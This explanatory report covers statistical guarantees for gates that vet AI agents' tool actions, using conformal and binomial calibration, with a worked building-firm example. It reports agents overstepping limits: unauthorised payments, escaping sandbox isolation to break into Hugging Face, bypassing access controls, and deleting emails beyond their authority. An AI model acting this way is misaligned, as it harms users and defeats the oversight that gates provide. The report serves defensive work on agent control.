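# Statistical guarantees for gating AI agent actions under distribution shift and unlabelled operating regimes

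## What is an action gate, and which error rates can be bounded?

An action gate is software that checks each action an AI agent proposes and decides, before the action takes effect, whether to permit it. An AI agent here means a large language model with access to tools. The model receives a request, selects a tool and its inputs, receives the result, and selects again. The tools may edit files, move money, call outside services or send email, and developers check actions beforehand because some, such as sending email, cannot be undone. Researchers call this check a guardrail, a shield, a runtime monitor or an interceptor; this report uses "gate" for all of them.

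AI agents sometimes take actions they were not permitted to take. OpenAI's public list of incidents involving misbehaving agents had 19 entries by mid-October 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one in which a model under test made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in July, models under evaluation got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

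A gate will let some harmful actions through and stop some harmless ones. The statistical questions are how often each error occurs and how much we can know about its frequency before deployment. A statistical guarantee bounds the frequency of one of these errors under stated assumptions.

### One decision, from proposal to verdict

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant with two tools, one for sending email and one for transferring money. The assistant must never email personal data to anyone off an approved list, never transfer more than a fixed cap to one recipient in one day, and send nothing once the user has revoked its access. Suppose the user runs a small building firm and asks the assistant to send the month's invoices to a new bookkeeper, who is not yet on the list. The assistant proposes an email with a spreadsheet attached, and the last sheet lists the employees'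 home addresses.

The gate holds the proposed call and passes it to a judge, the model or rule that gives a proposed action a risk score. The judge scores the email, the attachment and the request behind them together, from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more risk. Suppose the score is 0.35. The gate permits a proposal x when its score s(x) is below a threshold λ, so with λ = 0.2 it does not send the email. A second threshold can separate the actions the gate blocks from those it escalates to the user. For example, the gate might block scores of 0.7 or more and escalate scores from 0.2 up to 0.7. At 0.35 the email waits for the user, who sees the addresses and tells the assistant to leave that sheet out.

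Published designs differ more in vocabulary than in structure. *AgentWall* (2026) puts an interceptor in front of the user's machine, and a rule engine behind the interceptor allows an action, denies it or asks for approval. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) uses the verdicts allow, require review and deny. In its example, an agent that prepares a medication order from an out-of-date list must first refresh the list, and the order then goes to a clinician before it can take effect. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as routing the decision to a higher authority (a person, a more authorised agent or an external workflow) and suspending the agent until the answer arrives. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that human approval costs money and slows the system down. A gate that escalates everything is therefore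 not much better than one that blocks everything.

Raising the threshold λ permits more actions. At λ = 0 the gate blocks every action. This setting, known as block-all, meets any safety bound but has no practical use.

### Exact rules and fallible judges

The transfer cap needs no judge. The gate keeps a running daily total for each recipient, adds the proposed amount, and permits the transfer if the sum stays within the cap. With a cap of £500 and £420 already sent, the gate permits a transfer of up to £80. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes a similar system, Progent, which applies a deterministic check to the tool name and arguments of every call.

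Ray proves that a gate can enforce a policy exactly, without disturbing compliant behaviour, only if every violation becomes definite at some step that the gate can refuse. The policy "a confirmation eventually follows every payment" fails this condition. When the agent proposes a payment, the confirmation hasn't happened yet, so refusing the payment could block one that would have been confirmed. Once the payment is made, the gate can't reverse it.

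A proposed action may also be a program, such as a script. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no checkable rulebook can clear every program that never performs a forbidden operation without also clearing some that do, because safe behavior over any finite number of steps doesn't show that a program will always be safe. If the program is limited to T steps, the gate can check all of them, but in the worst case this takes about as long as running them.

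A permission can also work as written but not as its owner intended. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a reviewer's keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. The reviewer had set the permission to "Always" but assumed the agent would still ask him about offers.

Unlike a cap, a condition such as "contains private data" can't always be checked from the text of an email. A name and a street could be a supplier's published address or an employee's home. The scope of a user's instruction is also unclear. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts conventional access control, which draws a binary line, with authority that a user gives in ordinary language, whose limits depend on context. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies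 Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The researchers classed 7 as overreach, including reading the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget, which some users would presumably welcome.

A judge has to estimate such things and can get them wrong. Ray took 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, a test suite for agents under attack, and presented each one twice with the same action and instruction text, changing only whether the instruction came from the trusted user or from untrusted tool output. A judge with 3 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in about 56% of the pairs (counting ties as half), which is little better than chance. A judge with 7 billion parameters did so in about 97%. In another of the OpenAI incidents that Forlini describes, an automated grader did not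 consistently flag the behaviour of a model that had bypassed a government website's access controls.

Only the judge's error rate has to be estimated statistically. If the clock and ledger are trustworthy, the cap check applies the rule as written correctly to every transfer, including one that an attacker designs. A judge's error rate depends on both the judge and the population of cases, so the same judge may do well on supplier emails and badly on medical letters. We can estimate the rate by running the judge on cases whose right answers are already known and inferring from the results how it will do on the rest. A gate can combine the two kinds of check. Under Ray's email policy, the approved list is an exact check, and only messages to people off the list need a score from the judge.

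### Four error rates from one table

Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 proposals in a month, and a reviewer later finds that 40 were unsafe. The gate permitted 700 proposals, 6 of them unsafe. Escalated proposals count as blocked here, because the gate did not permit them on its own.

| | Permitted | Blocked | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 694 | 266 | 960 |
| Unsafe | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

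Four different rates come out of these counts, each with its own denominator.

| Error rate | Definition | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint harm rate | share of all proposals that are both unsafe and permitted | 6 / 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Miss rate | share of unsafe proposals that are permitted | 6 / 40 | 15% |
| Selective risk | share of permitted actions that are unsafe | 6 / 700 | 0.86% |
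| False-block rate | share of safe proposals that are blocked | 266 / 960 | 27.7% |

The first three rates count the same six actions but divide by different totals. A vendor who advertises the gate as "under 1% unsafe" and a critic who says it lets through about one in seven unsafe proposals may therefore both be reading this log correctly.

The joint harm rate equals the share of proposals that are unsafe times the miss rate (0.04 × 0.15). It also equals the share of proposals that the gate permits times the selective risk (0.70 × 0.0086). Neither share can exceed 1, so an upper bound on either the miss rate or the selective risk is also an upper bound on the joint harm rate. Otherwise, a bound on one of the four rates does not bound another.

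The joint harm rate and the selective risk depend on how common unsafe proposals are, as well as on how well the gate recognises them. If only 5 of 1,000 proposals in a month are unsafe, a gate that permits everything has a joint harm rate of 0.5%, which is within a 1% bound, but a miss rate of 100%. If a gate instead has a miss rate of 15% and a false-block rate of 27.7%, and the number of unsafe proposals per 1,000 rises from 40 to 200, as it might during an attack, the gate permits 30 unsafe actions and about 578 safe ones. The joint harm rate rises from 0.6% to 3% and the selective risk from 0.86% to 4.9%, although the gate is no worse at recognising unsafe proposals.

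A stricter threshold can move two of the rates in opposite directions. Suppose the operator lowers λ until only 100 proposals pass, and 3 of them are unsafe. Joint harm falls to 0.3%, but selective risk rises to 3%, because the remaining unsafe actions are the ones the judge scored lowest. The false-block rate is then about 90%.

Which rate to bound depends on who bears the losses from harmful actions. Joint harm suits an operator who is affected by every harmful action and wants to estimate the total harm from a given volume of proposals. Selective risk suits a person reviewing the executed actions, because it is the fraction of those actions that are harmful. Against attackers, the miss rate is probably the better target, since an attacker can raise the number of unsafe proposals at will and the miss rate does not depend on that number.

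An operator who bounds the other error rates cannot also set the false-block rate freely. Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses, to a single decision whose circumstances the gate does not influence. For any tolerated miss rate there is a lowest attainable false-block rate, and no way of thresholding, combining or wrapping the same information gets below it. A judge may therefore be too weak to meet a requirement such as "miss at most 5% of violations and block at most 10% of safe actions" at any threshold.

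### From past cases to the next one

The figures in the table describe one past month, and the 15% miss rate is based on only 40 unsafe cases, so its conventional 95% interval is roughly 7% to 29%. To draw conclusions about the next proposal, the operator needs a calibration set, which consists of labelled past cases used to set the gate's threshold but not to train the judge. A judge usually does better on its training cases than on new ones, so a threshold set on training cases would be too lenient.

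The criterion used to label cases determines which errors a gate's guarantee covers. Zhang and colleagues open with a user who asks her agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions but also archives and deletes several messages itself, though no important email is lost. A labeller checking for harm would mark those deletions safe, while one checking for authorisation would mark them unsafe. Across 6,864 runs, Zhang and colleagues found that agents acted outside their authority in 19.2%. On matched tasks, agents did so about as often when the action caused no direct harm (20.8%) as when it did (17.9%). Setting a gate's threshold from harm labels therefore does not bound the rate of harmless but unauthorised actions.

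Generalizing from calibration cases to the next case relies on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration and deployment cases would not change their joint distribution. Under this assumption, the data give no statistical clue to which case came last. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck without replacement are also exchangeable, even though each card changes the odds for the rest, so the assumption is somewhat weaker than independence.

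If 40 unsafe calibration cases and one new unsafe case are exchangeable, each of the 41 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new one scores lowest with probability 1/41, ignoring ties. Conformal risk control uses this kind of symmetry to set a threshold that keeps the expected loss on the next exchangeable case below a target, without further knowledge of how the scores are distributed. To bound the miss rate, Ray needs only the unsafe cases to be exchangeable with one another. The jump from 40 unsafe proposals to 200 would not invalidate this bound, provided that the extra 160 were the same kind of proposal as before, but it could invalidate a bound on joint harm.

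Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of calibration cases and that of deployment cases. It can happen gradually, as when the building firm takes on foreign clients and its correspondence slowly changes, or suddenly, when the operating regime changes. An operating regime is a condition of deployment that affects which actions the agent proposes or which of them are safe. For example, when the assistant moves from a test system to the live one, the same transfer call now moves real money. An incoming email with planted instructions changes what the assistant proposes. A new version of the payment tool may read "500" as pounds where the old version read it as pence, making a previously safe proposal unsafe.

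In a controlled comparison by Zhang and colleagues, agents exceeded their authority more often under everyday pressures (23.5% of runs) than under malicious injections (17.6%).

A regime label records which regime a case came from. For some regimes the label is easy to obtain, since a log can store the tool's version number and whether the system was live. Hostile input comes with no such field, and sometimes the people in charge cannot tell which regime they are looking at. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and the complaint, as summarised in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), alleges that on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a search for vulnerabilities inside the company's test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI took the activity for part of a capability evaluation and let the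 programme continue. A search for vulnerabilities may be the assigned work in such an evaluation but is the start of an attack outside one, and the alert alone was not enough to tell which was under way.

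## How is a gate's threshold calibrated?

To calibrate a gate, an operator runs the judge on the calibration set and uses the scores and labels to choose the threshold λ. We assume for now that no regime changes between calibration and deployment, so old and new cases are exchangeable. The operator wants the loosest threshold that keeps the chosen error rate below a target α, because a tighter threshold blocks more safe actions.

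Choosing the loosest λ that keeps the error rate on the calibration set at or below α makes the gate slightly too loose. The calibration rate is only a noisy estimate of the true rate, and an operator who takes the loosest threshold that passes will tend to pick one that passed by luck. Statisticians correct for this in two ways. Conformal methods, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, keep the error rate below α on average over all possible calibration sets. High-probability methods, which descend from work on tolerance regions in the 1940s, make it unlikely that the operator's particular gate exceeds α.

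### From ranks to a threshold

An operator who wants a miss rate of at most 5% can calibrate the gate on the 40 unsafe cases from the building firm's monthly log, sorted by score from lowest to highest. Under exchangeability, the next unsafe proposal is equally likely to land in any of the 41 positions below, between or above those scores. If the operator sets λ at the second-lowest score, the gate misses the new proposal only when it lands in one of the bottom two positions, which has probability 2/41, or 4.9%. Setting λ at the third-lowest score would give 3/41, or 7.3%, which is too high.

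In general, with n unsafe cases, the operator finds the largest whole number k for which k/(n + 1) is at most α and sets λ at the k-th lowest unsafe score. The argument assumes nothing about the distribution of scores or the quality of the judge. A judge that scores at random gets the same guarantee, but its gate also blocks about 95% of safe actions.

This is split conformal prediction, adapted to a gate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) presents the method in its original setting, where a model returns a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. A score measures how badly each candidate fits. The set includes every candidate whose score is no higher than the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th lowest calibration score. This set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. "Split" refers to dividing the labelled data into one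 part for training the model and another for calibration. Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both purposes, but has to refit the model for every candidate answer.

The judge has to be fixed before calibration starts. If an operator tries two judges on the calibration set and keeps the one that does better there, the guarantee no longer holds, so the comparison needs separate data.

Tied scores are a smaller problem. Language-model judges often return round numbers such as 0.2, so several unsafe cases may share the score at which the operator sets λ. The gate permits only scores below λ, so it blocks all of these cases. The miss rate then falls further below the target than necessary, and the gate blocks some safe actions it could have permitted. Without ties, the miss rate is at most 1/(n + 1) below the target.

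### Conformal risk control

The rank argument covers errors that either happen or don't, within one class of cases. An operator may instead want to bound the joint harm rate, or the average amount of money lost. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to such losses. For joint harm, a case has a loss of 1 if it is unsafe and the gate permits it at threshold λ, and a loss of 0 otherwise. The operator chooses the loosest λ at which

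(total loss on the n calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next exchangeable case is then at most α.

To see why, suppose the operator also had the next case and its label. The operator could then find the loosest threshold, λ*, at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. Under exchangeability the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ* is also at most α. In practice the operator doesn't have the next label, so the added 1 in the formula assigns that case the largest loss it could have. This makes the chosen threshold at least as strict as λ*, and a stricter threshold can't increase the loss.

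With 500 calibration cases and a 2% target, the total loss plus 1 can be at most 0.02 × 501, or 10.02, so the gate can permit at most 9 unsafe proposals in the calibration set. If 4% of proposals are unsafe, as in the firm's log, the 500 cases include about 20 unsafe ones. A gate that permits 9 of them has a miss rate of around 45% but still meets the 2% target for joint harm. An operator who finds this miss rate unacceptable should bound it directly.

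If the largest possible loss is B instead of 1, B replaces the 1 in the rule. Suppose the loss is the amount sent in a wrong transfer, which the firm's policy caps at £500. To keep the average loss to at most £2 per proposal, the total loss on 500 cases plus £500 must be at most £1,002. The losses on those cases can therefore total at most £502, or about one wrong transfer of the maximum size. The rule could not be applied without the cap, because there would be no B.

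### Why the loss must be monotone

The last step of the proof requires a monotone loss, meaning that tightening the threshold never increases the loss on any case. Misses and joint harm meet this requirement because a gate that blocks an action at one threshold also blocks it at every stricter one. A loss that counts interrupted work as well as harm violates it, because tightening the threshold interrupts more work.

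Selective risk isn't monotone either. In the firm's log, a stricter threshold raised it from 0.86% to 3%. With such a measure, a threshold stricter than λ* can carry more risk than λ*. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how badly the guarantee can fail by constructing non-monotone losses whose expected value comes arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. They restore the guarantee by replacing each case's loss at λ with its largest loss at λ or any stricter threshold, but the resulting threshold is useful only if the original loss was nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) address the same problem.

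### An average over gates, or the gate in hand

Conformal risk control gives a marginal guarantee. It holds on average over calibration sets and deployment cases, so an unlucky calibration set can still produce a gate that exceeds the target for as long as it runs. (It also averages over kinds of case, so a gate can do worse than α on medical letters if it does better on invoices.)

An experiment in *Conformal Risk Control* shows how large the variation can be. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, using 1,000 images and a target of missing at most 10% of polyp pixels, then tested it on 781 other images. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average met the 10% target, but a spread that wide means many individual runs exceeded it. Some of the spread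 comes from the limited number of test images.

If the cases are independent draws from one population and the scores have no ties, the true error rate exactly follows a Beta distribution across calibration sets, as the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows. For the gate that lets through 9 of 500 calibration cases, the distribution's parameters are 10 and 491, which gives a mean of 2.0% and a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The true joint harm rate exceeds 2% for about 46% of calibration sets. An operator who deploys one gate and tells a client that its joint harm rate is below 2% therefore has about a 54% chance of being right.

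A high-probability guarantee bounds the true error rate of the specific gate that was calibrated, and the bound fails for at most a stated share δ of calibration sets, often 5% or 10%. It assumes that the cases are independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Without independence, even a large calibration set may not resemble the population it came from.

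### Binomial bounds and risk-controlling prediction sets

If the operator fixed the threshold in advance, the number of unsafe permits among 500 independent cases follows a binomial distribution. If the true joint harm rate were exactly 2%, the gate would permit 10 unsafe actions on average. It would permit 4 or fewer with probability 2.8%, and 5 or fewer with probability 6.5%. The operator can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 2% if the gate permits 4 unsafe actions, but not if it permits 5.

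The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound is the highest true rate at which the observed count or a lower one would still have at least a 5% chance. It is about 1.8% for 4 unsafe permits in 500, and about 3.1% for the 9 that conformal risk control allows.

However, operators rarely have a threshold fixed in advance. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) shows how to choose one from the same data. The operator computes the upper bound at every threshold and takes the loosest λ for which the bound is below α there and at all stricter thresholds. Testing many thresholds this way doesn't increase the chance of error if the risk is monotone. The gate is too loose only if the chosen λ is looser than the threshold at which the true risk is exactly α, which the operator doesn't need to know. This can happen only if the upper bound at that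 threshold is below α, and by construction the probability of that is at most δ.

In the 500-case example, the operator sets λ at the fifth-lowest unsafe score, so that 4 unsafe cases pass. Averaged over calibration sets, such a gate has a joint harm rate of 5/501, or about 1%. The operator has thus given up half of the 2% allowance, on average, and in return can be about 97% sure of staying within it. (The confidence is above 95% because counts are whole numbers.)

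For losses other than 0 and 1, the operator needs a different bound. The simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the average calibration loss. With 500 cases and δ = 5%, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, so the operator can't use this bound to certify a 2% target even when every loss is zero. Bates and colleagues include it only as an illustration. They recommend the exact binomial bound for losses of 0 or 1 and, for other bounded losses, a bound due to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that accounts for how much the losses vary. They also prove that if losses have no maximum, any method that is valid for every such distribution must return an infinite bound at least 1 − δ of the time.

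### Learn then Test

Suppose the operator writes ten versions of the judge's prompt, each with its own fixed threshold, and wants to deploy whichever blocks the fewest safe actions. These ten gates have no natural order from strict to loose, so the monotone argument doesn't apply. If all ten actually exceed the 2% target, each still has up to a 5% chance of passing its test. The chance that at least one passes could then be as high as 50%, or 40% if the tests are independent.

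*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats this as multiple hypothesis testing. For each candidate setting, the hypothesis to reject is that its risk exceeds α. The operator computes a p-value, the probability of a calibration result at least this good if the hypothesis were true, and certifies the setting if the p-value is small enough. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates, so with ten candidates the cutoff for each p-value falls from 5% to 0.5%. In the 500-case example, this reduces the acceptable number of unsafe permits from 4 to 2. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting then meets the target, so the operator can use the same data to choose among them.

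Fixed-sequence testing is less conservative. The operator orders the candidate settings from most to least promising before looking at the calibration data, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. A bad setting can be certified only if the first bad setting in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most 5%.

The method can handle selective risk because it doesn't need the risk to be monotone. It can also bound several risks together, or set several thresholds at once, such as one for blocking and one for escalation. The natural order for testing selective risk is from strict to loose thresholds, but a strict threshold permits few calibration cases, which give little evidence about the risk. To certify a selective risk below 2% at 95% confidence, a gate must permit at least 149 calibration cases, none of them unsafe. If the sequence starts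 at a threshold that permits only 50, it fails at the first test and certifies nothing. The operator should therefore use the training data to find a starting threshold loose enough to permit several hundred calibration cases.

*Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) describes an alternative for monotone losses. It computes upper bounds that hold simultaneously at every threshold in a range, so a user can look at the trade-offs between risks before choosing a threshold.

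### How many cases are enough

Each method has a minimum sample size, below which no threshold passes and the gate must block everything. Conformal risk control with a 1% target needs at least 99 cases, because the value it compares with the target is 1/(n + 1) even when the calibration set has no unsafe permits. The exact binomial bound at 95% confidence needs 299 cases without an unsafe permit, because 0.99^n must be at most 0.05.

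| Method | Guarantee | Unsafe permits allowed in 500 cases, 2% target | Smallest sample for a 1% target, with no unsafe permits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformal risk control | on average | 9 | 99 |
| Exact binomial bound, monotone risk | 95% confidence | 4 | 299 |
| Exact binomial bound, Bonferroni over ten settings | 95% confidence | 2 | 528 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, monotone risk | 95% confidence | no threshold passes | 14,979 |

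Any labelled proposal counts as a case for joint harm, but only unsafe proposals count for the miss rate, and these are rare. If 4% of proposals are unsafe, the firm would have to label about 2,475 to find 99 unsafe ones and about 7,475 to find 299. At 1,000 proposals a month, that would take about two and a half months and seven and a half months. Operators can collect unsafe cases faster by writing them or staging attacks, but exchangeability then becomes doubtful because staged attacks may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones.

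A calibration set close to the minimum size also makes the threshold sensitive to labelling errors. With exactly 99 unsafe cases and a 1% target, λ equals the lowest unsafe score, so one wrong label can change it. If a reviewer marks a harmless, low-scoring email as unsafe, the gate may block nearly everything. If the reviewer misses the unsafe case with the lowest score, the threshold will be too high and the guarantee no longer holds.

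### Calibrating on unsafe cases alone

The rank method at the start used only the unsafe cases to set λ. This follows Neyman and Pearson's approach to hypothesis testing, which puts a firm limit on the more serious error and then makes the other as small as possible. For a gate, the more serious error is usually a miss. The operator uses the safe cases afterwards to estimate how many safe actions the gate will block.

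Leaving out the safe cases makes the sample smaller. With 40 unsafe cases, the lowest miss rate the firm can guarantee on average is 1/41, or 2.4%, so a 2% target results in a threshold that blocks every action. Guaranteeing a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence would require 59 unsafe cases. Ray proves a marginal guarantee, one that holds on average, for tool-using agents and notes that the calibrated threshold may block every action. This happened at a 5% target for every judge he calibrated on half of 35 unsafe items. No judge could have avoided it, because even with 18 cases the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed on average is 1/19, or 5.3%.

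The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that a gate achieves the lowest possible false-block rate for a given miss rate by using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the proposal is unsafe divided by its probability if the proposal is safe. The gate blocks proposals whose ratio is above a threshold, allows those below it, and, if necessary, decides at random when the ratio equals the threshold.

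Suppose a judge rates each proposal low, medium or high, with these frequencies:

| Rating | Share of safe proposals | Share of unsafe proposals | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 70% | 2% | 0.03 |
| Medium | 25% | 18% | 0.72 |
| High | 5% | 80% | 16 |

A gate that blocks only proposals rated "high" misses 20% of unsafe proposals and blocks 5% of safe ones. If it also blocks those rated "medium", it misses 2% and blocks 30%. Among rules based on these ratings, the best one that misses exactly 5% permits each medium proposal with probability 1/6 and blocks 25.8% of safe proposals. No gate using this judge's ratings can therefore miss at most 5% and block at most 10%, however large the calibration set.

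More information can change this. Suppose the gate also checks whether the recipient is on the approved list. Of the 25% of safe proposals rated medium, 20 percentage points go to approved recipients and 5 to others. Of the 18% of unsafe proposals rated medium, 3 percentage points go to approved recipients and 15 to others. A gate that permits "low", and "medium" only for approved recipients, misses 5% of unsafe proposals and blocks 10% of safe ones, which meets the requirement. Ray shows that adding information never worsens the best achievable trade-off, though it doesn't always improve it at the operator's chosen miss rate.

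A threshold on the judge's score reaches this frontier only if higher scores always go with higher likelihood ratios. A judge that returns 0.5 whenever it can't parse an attachment may violate this condition, since unreadable attachments could be more dangerous than ones it rates 0.6. The conformal guarantee still holds for such a judge, but the gate will block more safe actions than necessary.

### When no useful threshold can be certified

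*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) examines how often calibration succeeds in practice, using text tasks rather than agent actions. A language model extracts names or data fields, answers questions or classifies passages, and the system either releases the answer or abstains. Despite the title, the guarantee is a high-probability bound (90% confidence) on the average error among released answers, which corresponds to a bound on a gate's selective risk.

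Kotte first derives the minimum share of answers that any method must withhold to keep the error rate among released answers at or below a target α. Let μ be the error rate if the system releases everything, and p the share it releases. The released answers contribute at most αp to μ, and the withheld ones at most 1 − p, even if all are wrong. So μ is at most αp + (1 − p), and the share withheld must be at least (μ − α)/(1 − α). A 72-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 24% on one name-extraction task has to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to meet a 10% target. A 3-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 42% has to withhold at least 35.6%.

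This limit is usually mild for gates because unsafe proposals are rare. With 4% unsafe proposals and a 1% target for selective risk, a gate must block at least 3% of proposals. If an attack raises the unsafe share to 20%, the minimum rises to 19%. The firm's gate blocked 30% to reach a selective risk of 0.86%. With a perfect judge, it could have reached the same risk by blocking just over 3%. Most of the extra proposals it blocked were the 266 safe ones that the judge scored above the six unsafe ones that got through.

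Kotte tested six open-weight models on eight datasets, with up to six confidence scores and four error targets from 5% to 20%, for a total of 716 configurations. Kotte could certify a threshold in 51 of them with Hoeffding's inequality, 72 with a bound that uses the variance of the losses, and 80 (11%) with a betting-based bound, which accumulates evidence case by case. None of the certified configurations exceeded its target on held-out data. The successes were concentrated where errors were rare or varied little. The system could release everything when extracting structured data fields, where the average error was 3%, but no threshold passed even at a 20% target on a set of open-domain questions with an average error of 80%.

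The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones make fewer errors, so the 11% probably understates what is possible now. The comparison between bounds should stay valid for longer. When Kotte used only a tenth of the data for calibration, the betting-based bound certified 4.2% of configurations, compared with 1.1% for Hoeffding's inequality, so the choice of bound matters most to operators with few labelled cases. Combining several confidence scores into one improved the ranking of answers slightly on average, but it never certified a configuration that no single score had certified.

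## How can a gate select a set of safe actions?

Many agents generate several candidate actions at each step. A gate can score all of them and return a permitted set for the agent to choose from. Suppose the building firm's assistant drafts 20 ways to send the invoices to the new bookkeeper, such as emailing the whole spreadsheet, emailing it without the last sheet, sharing a link or first asking the user to confirm the address.

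Statistical methods offer two kinds of guarantee about such a set. A coverage guarantee means that the set probably contains a correct action, while an all-safe guarantee means that it probably contains only safe actions. Returning all 20 candidates gives the highest coverage but also the highest chance of including an unsafe action. Returning none removes that chance but gives no coverage. Conformal prediction in its original form guarantees coverage, which is less useful for a gate than an all-safe guarantee.

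### Sets that contain a correct action

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, an early example of coverage applied to a language model's actions. KnowNo is a system for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. It prompts a language model to write four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds an option E for anything not listed. A second prompt asks the model which option is right, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence. KnowNo sets a confidence threshold by conformal prediction, using 400 scenarios with known answers. In a new scenario, the prediction set contains every option above the threshold. If there is only one, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person picks from the set, or stops the robot if the right option is missing.

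If the person always answers correctly, the chosen step is therefore wrong only when the set lacks the right option. Ren and colleagues chose the threshold to give a high-probability guarantee, in which the coverage target holds for 99% of calibration sets.

In a kitchen experiment with an 85% target, the robot's plan was right in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It asked in 67% of trials. It completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of step and not its physical execution. Another test, without the physical robot, used GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E. The plan was again right 87% of the time, but the help rate rose to 86%. Current models would need less help, but a weaker model should still produce larger sets and more questions rather than more errors.

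One of the kitchen instructions was to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl a confidence of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, and the threshold is 0.3, so the set contains both. The set meets the coverage requirement because it includes the plastic bowl, but it also includes an action that could start a fire. KnowNo avoids this danger by leaving the choice to a person, whereas an agent that chose from the set by itself could pick the metal bowl.

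Coverage also doesn't bound the error rate among sets with a single member. The robot acted without help in 33% of the kitchen trials. If the 15% of trials allowed to fail were all among these, 45% of its unaided choices would be wrong. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) measured this effect on a drug-discovery dataset in which 3% of molecules were active against HIV. Among molecules whose 90% prediction set contained only the label "active", about 80% were inactive. At 99% coverage, more than 35% were still inactive.

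No threshold can provide coverage if the agent hasn't generated an acceptable action. For example, if 8% of steps have no acceptable candidate, 95% coverage is impossible. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, a 2026 paper, therefore estimates a minimum feasible error rate from the calibration set and guarantees coverage only for target error rates above that minimum. KnowNo's option E instead lets a person supply the missing action.

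### How the agent's choice changes the risk

Suppose a gate permits 20 actions and each is unsafe with probability 1%, independently of the others. An agent that chooses at random takes an unsafe action 1% of the time. An agent that prefers unsafe actions can take one whenever the set contains any, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

Even an agent that isn't malicious will choose unsafe actions more often than chance would suggest if it favours short plans, because unsafe actions are often more convenient. For example, emailing a whole spreadsheet takes fewer steps than first removing the sheet with the home addresses.

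The 18% figure assumes that each candidate is unsafe independently of the others. If all 20 candidates attach the same spreadsheet, they may all be unsafe together, in which case the chance that the set contains an unsafe action stays at 1%. If no two are ever unsafe at the same step, the chance is 20%. An operator rarely knows how the errors overlap or which actions the agent prefers, so it is safer to bound the chance that the set contains any unsafe action.

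### The any-unsafe loss

A gate can select a set of safe actions by applying conformal risk control to whole steps. *CORA* (2026) uses this method to gate agents that operate mobile apps, bounding the joint harm rate of single proposed actions. For a set, the loss is 1 if any permitted action is unsafe and 0 otherwise. This loss is monotone because a stricter threshold can only remove actions from the set.

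Each calibration case is now a step with all its candidates. For each step, the operator records the lowest score the judge gave an unsafe candidate. With 500 steps and a 1% target, the total loss plus 1 can be at most 5.01, so the gate can permit an unsafe action in at most 4 calibration steps. The operator therefore sets λ at the fifth-lowest recorded score. On average over calibration sets, the probability that the permitted set at the next exchangeable step contains an unsafe action is at most 1%, whatever the agent prefers.

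Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives*, developed a more general version for tasks such as drug screening, where every false lead uses up a laboratory test. Their method keeps the number of wrong members in the set at or below k with probability at least 1 − δ, and setting k = 0 gives the any-unsafe loss. They point out that the candidates within a case can depend on one another in any way, as long as the cases are exchangeable.

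The method also scores whole sets, not just individual candidates. A second model learns to predict how many members of a set are wrong, and the method adds candidates in order of rank until this prediction passes a calibrated threshold. In a gate, such a model might learn that 20 emails with the same attachment are about as risky as one.

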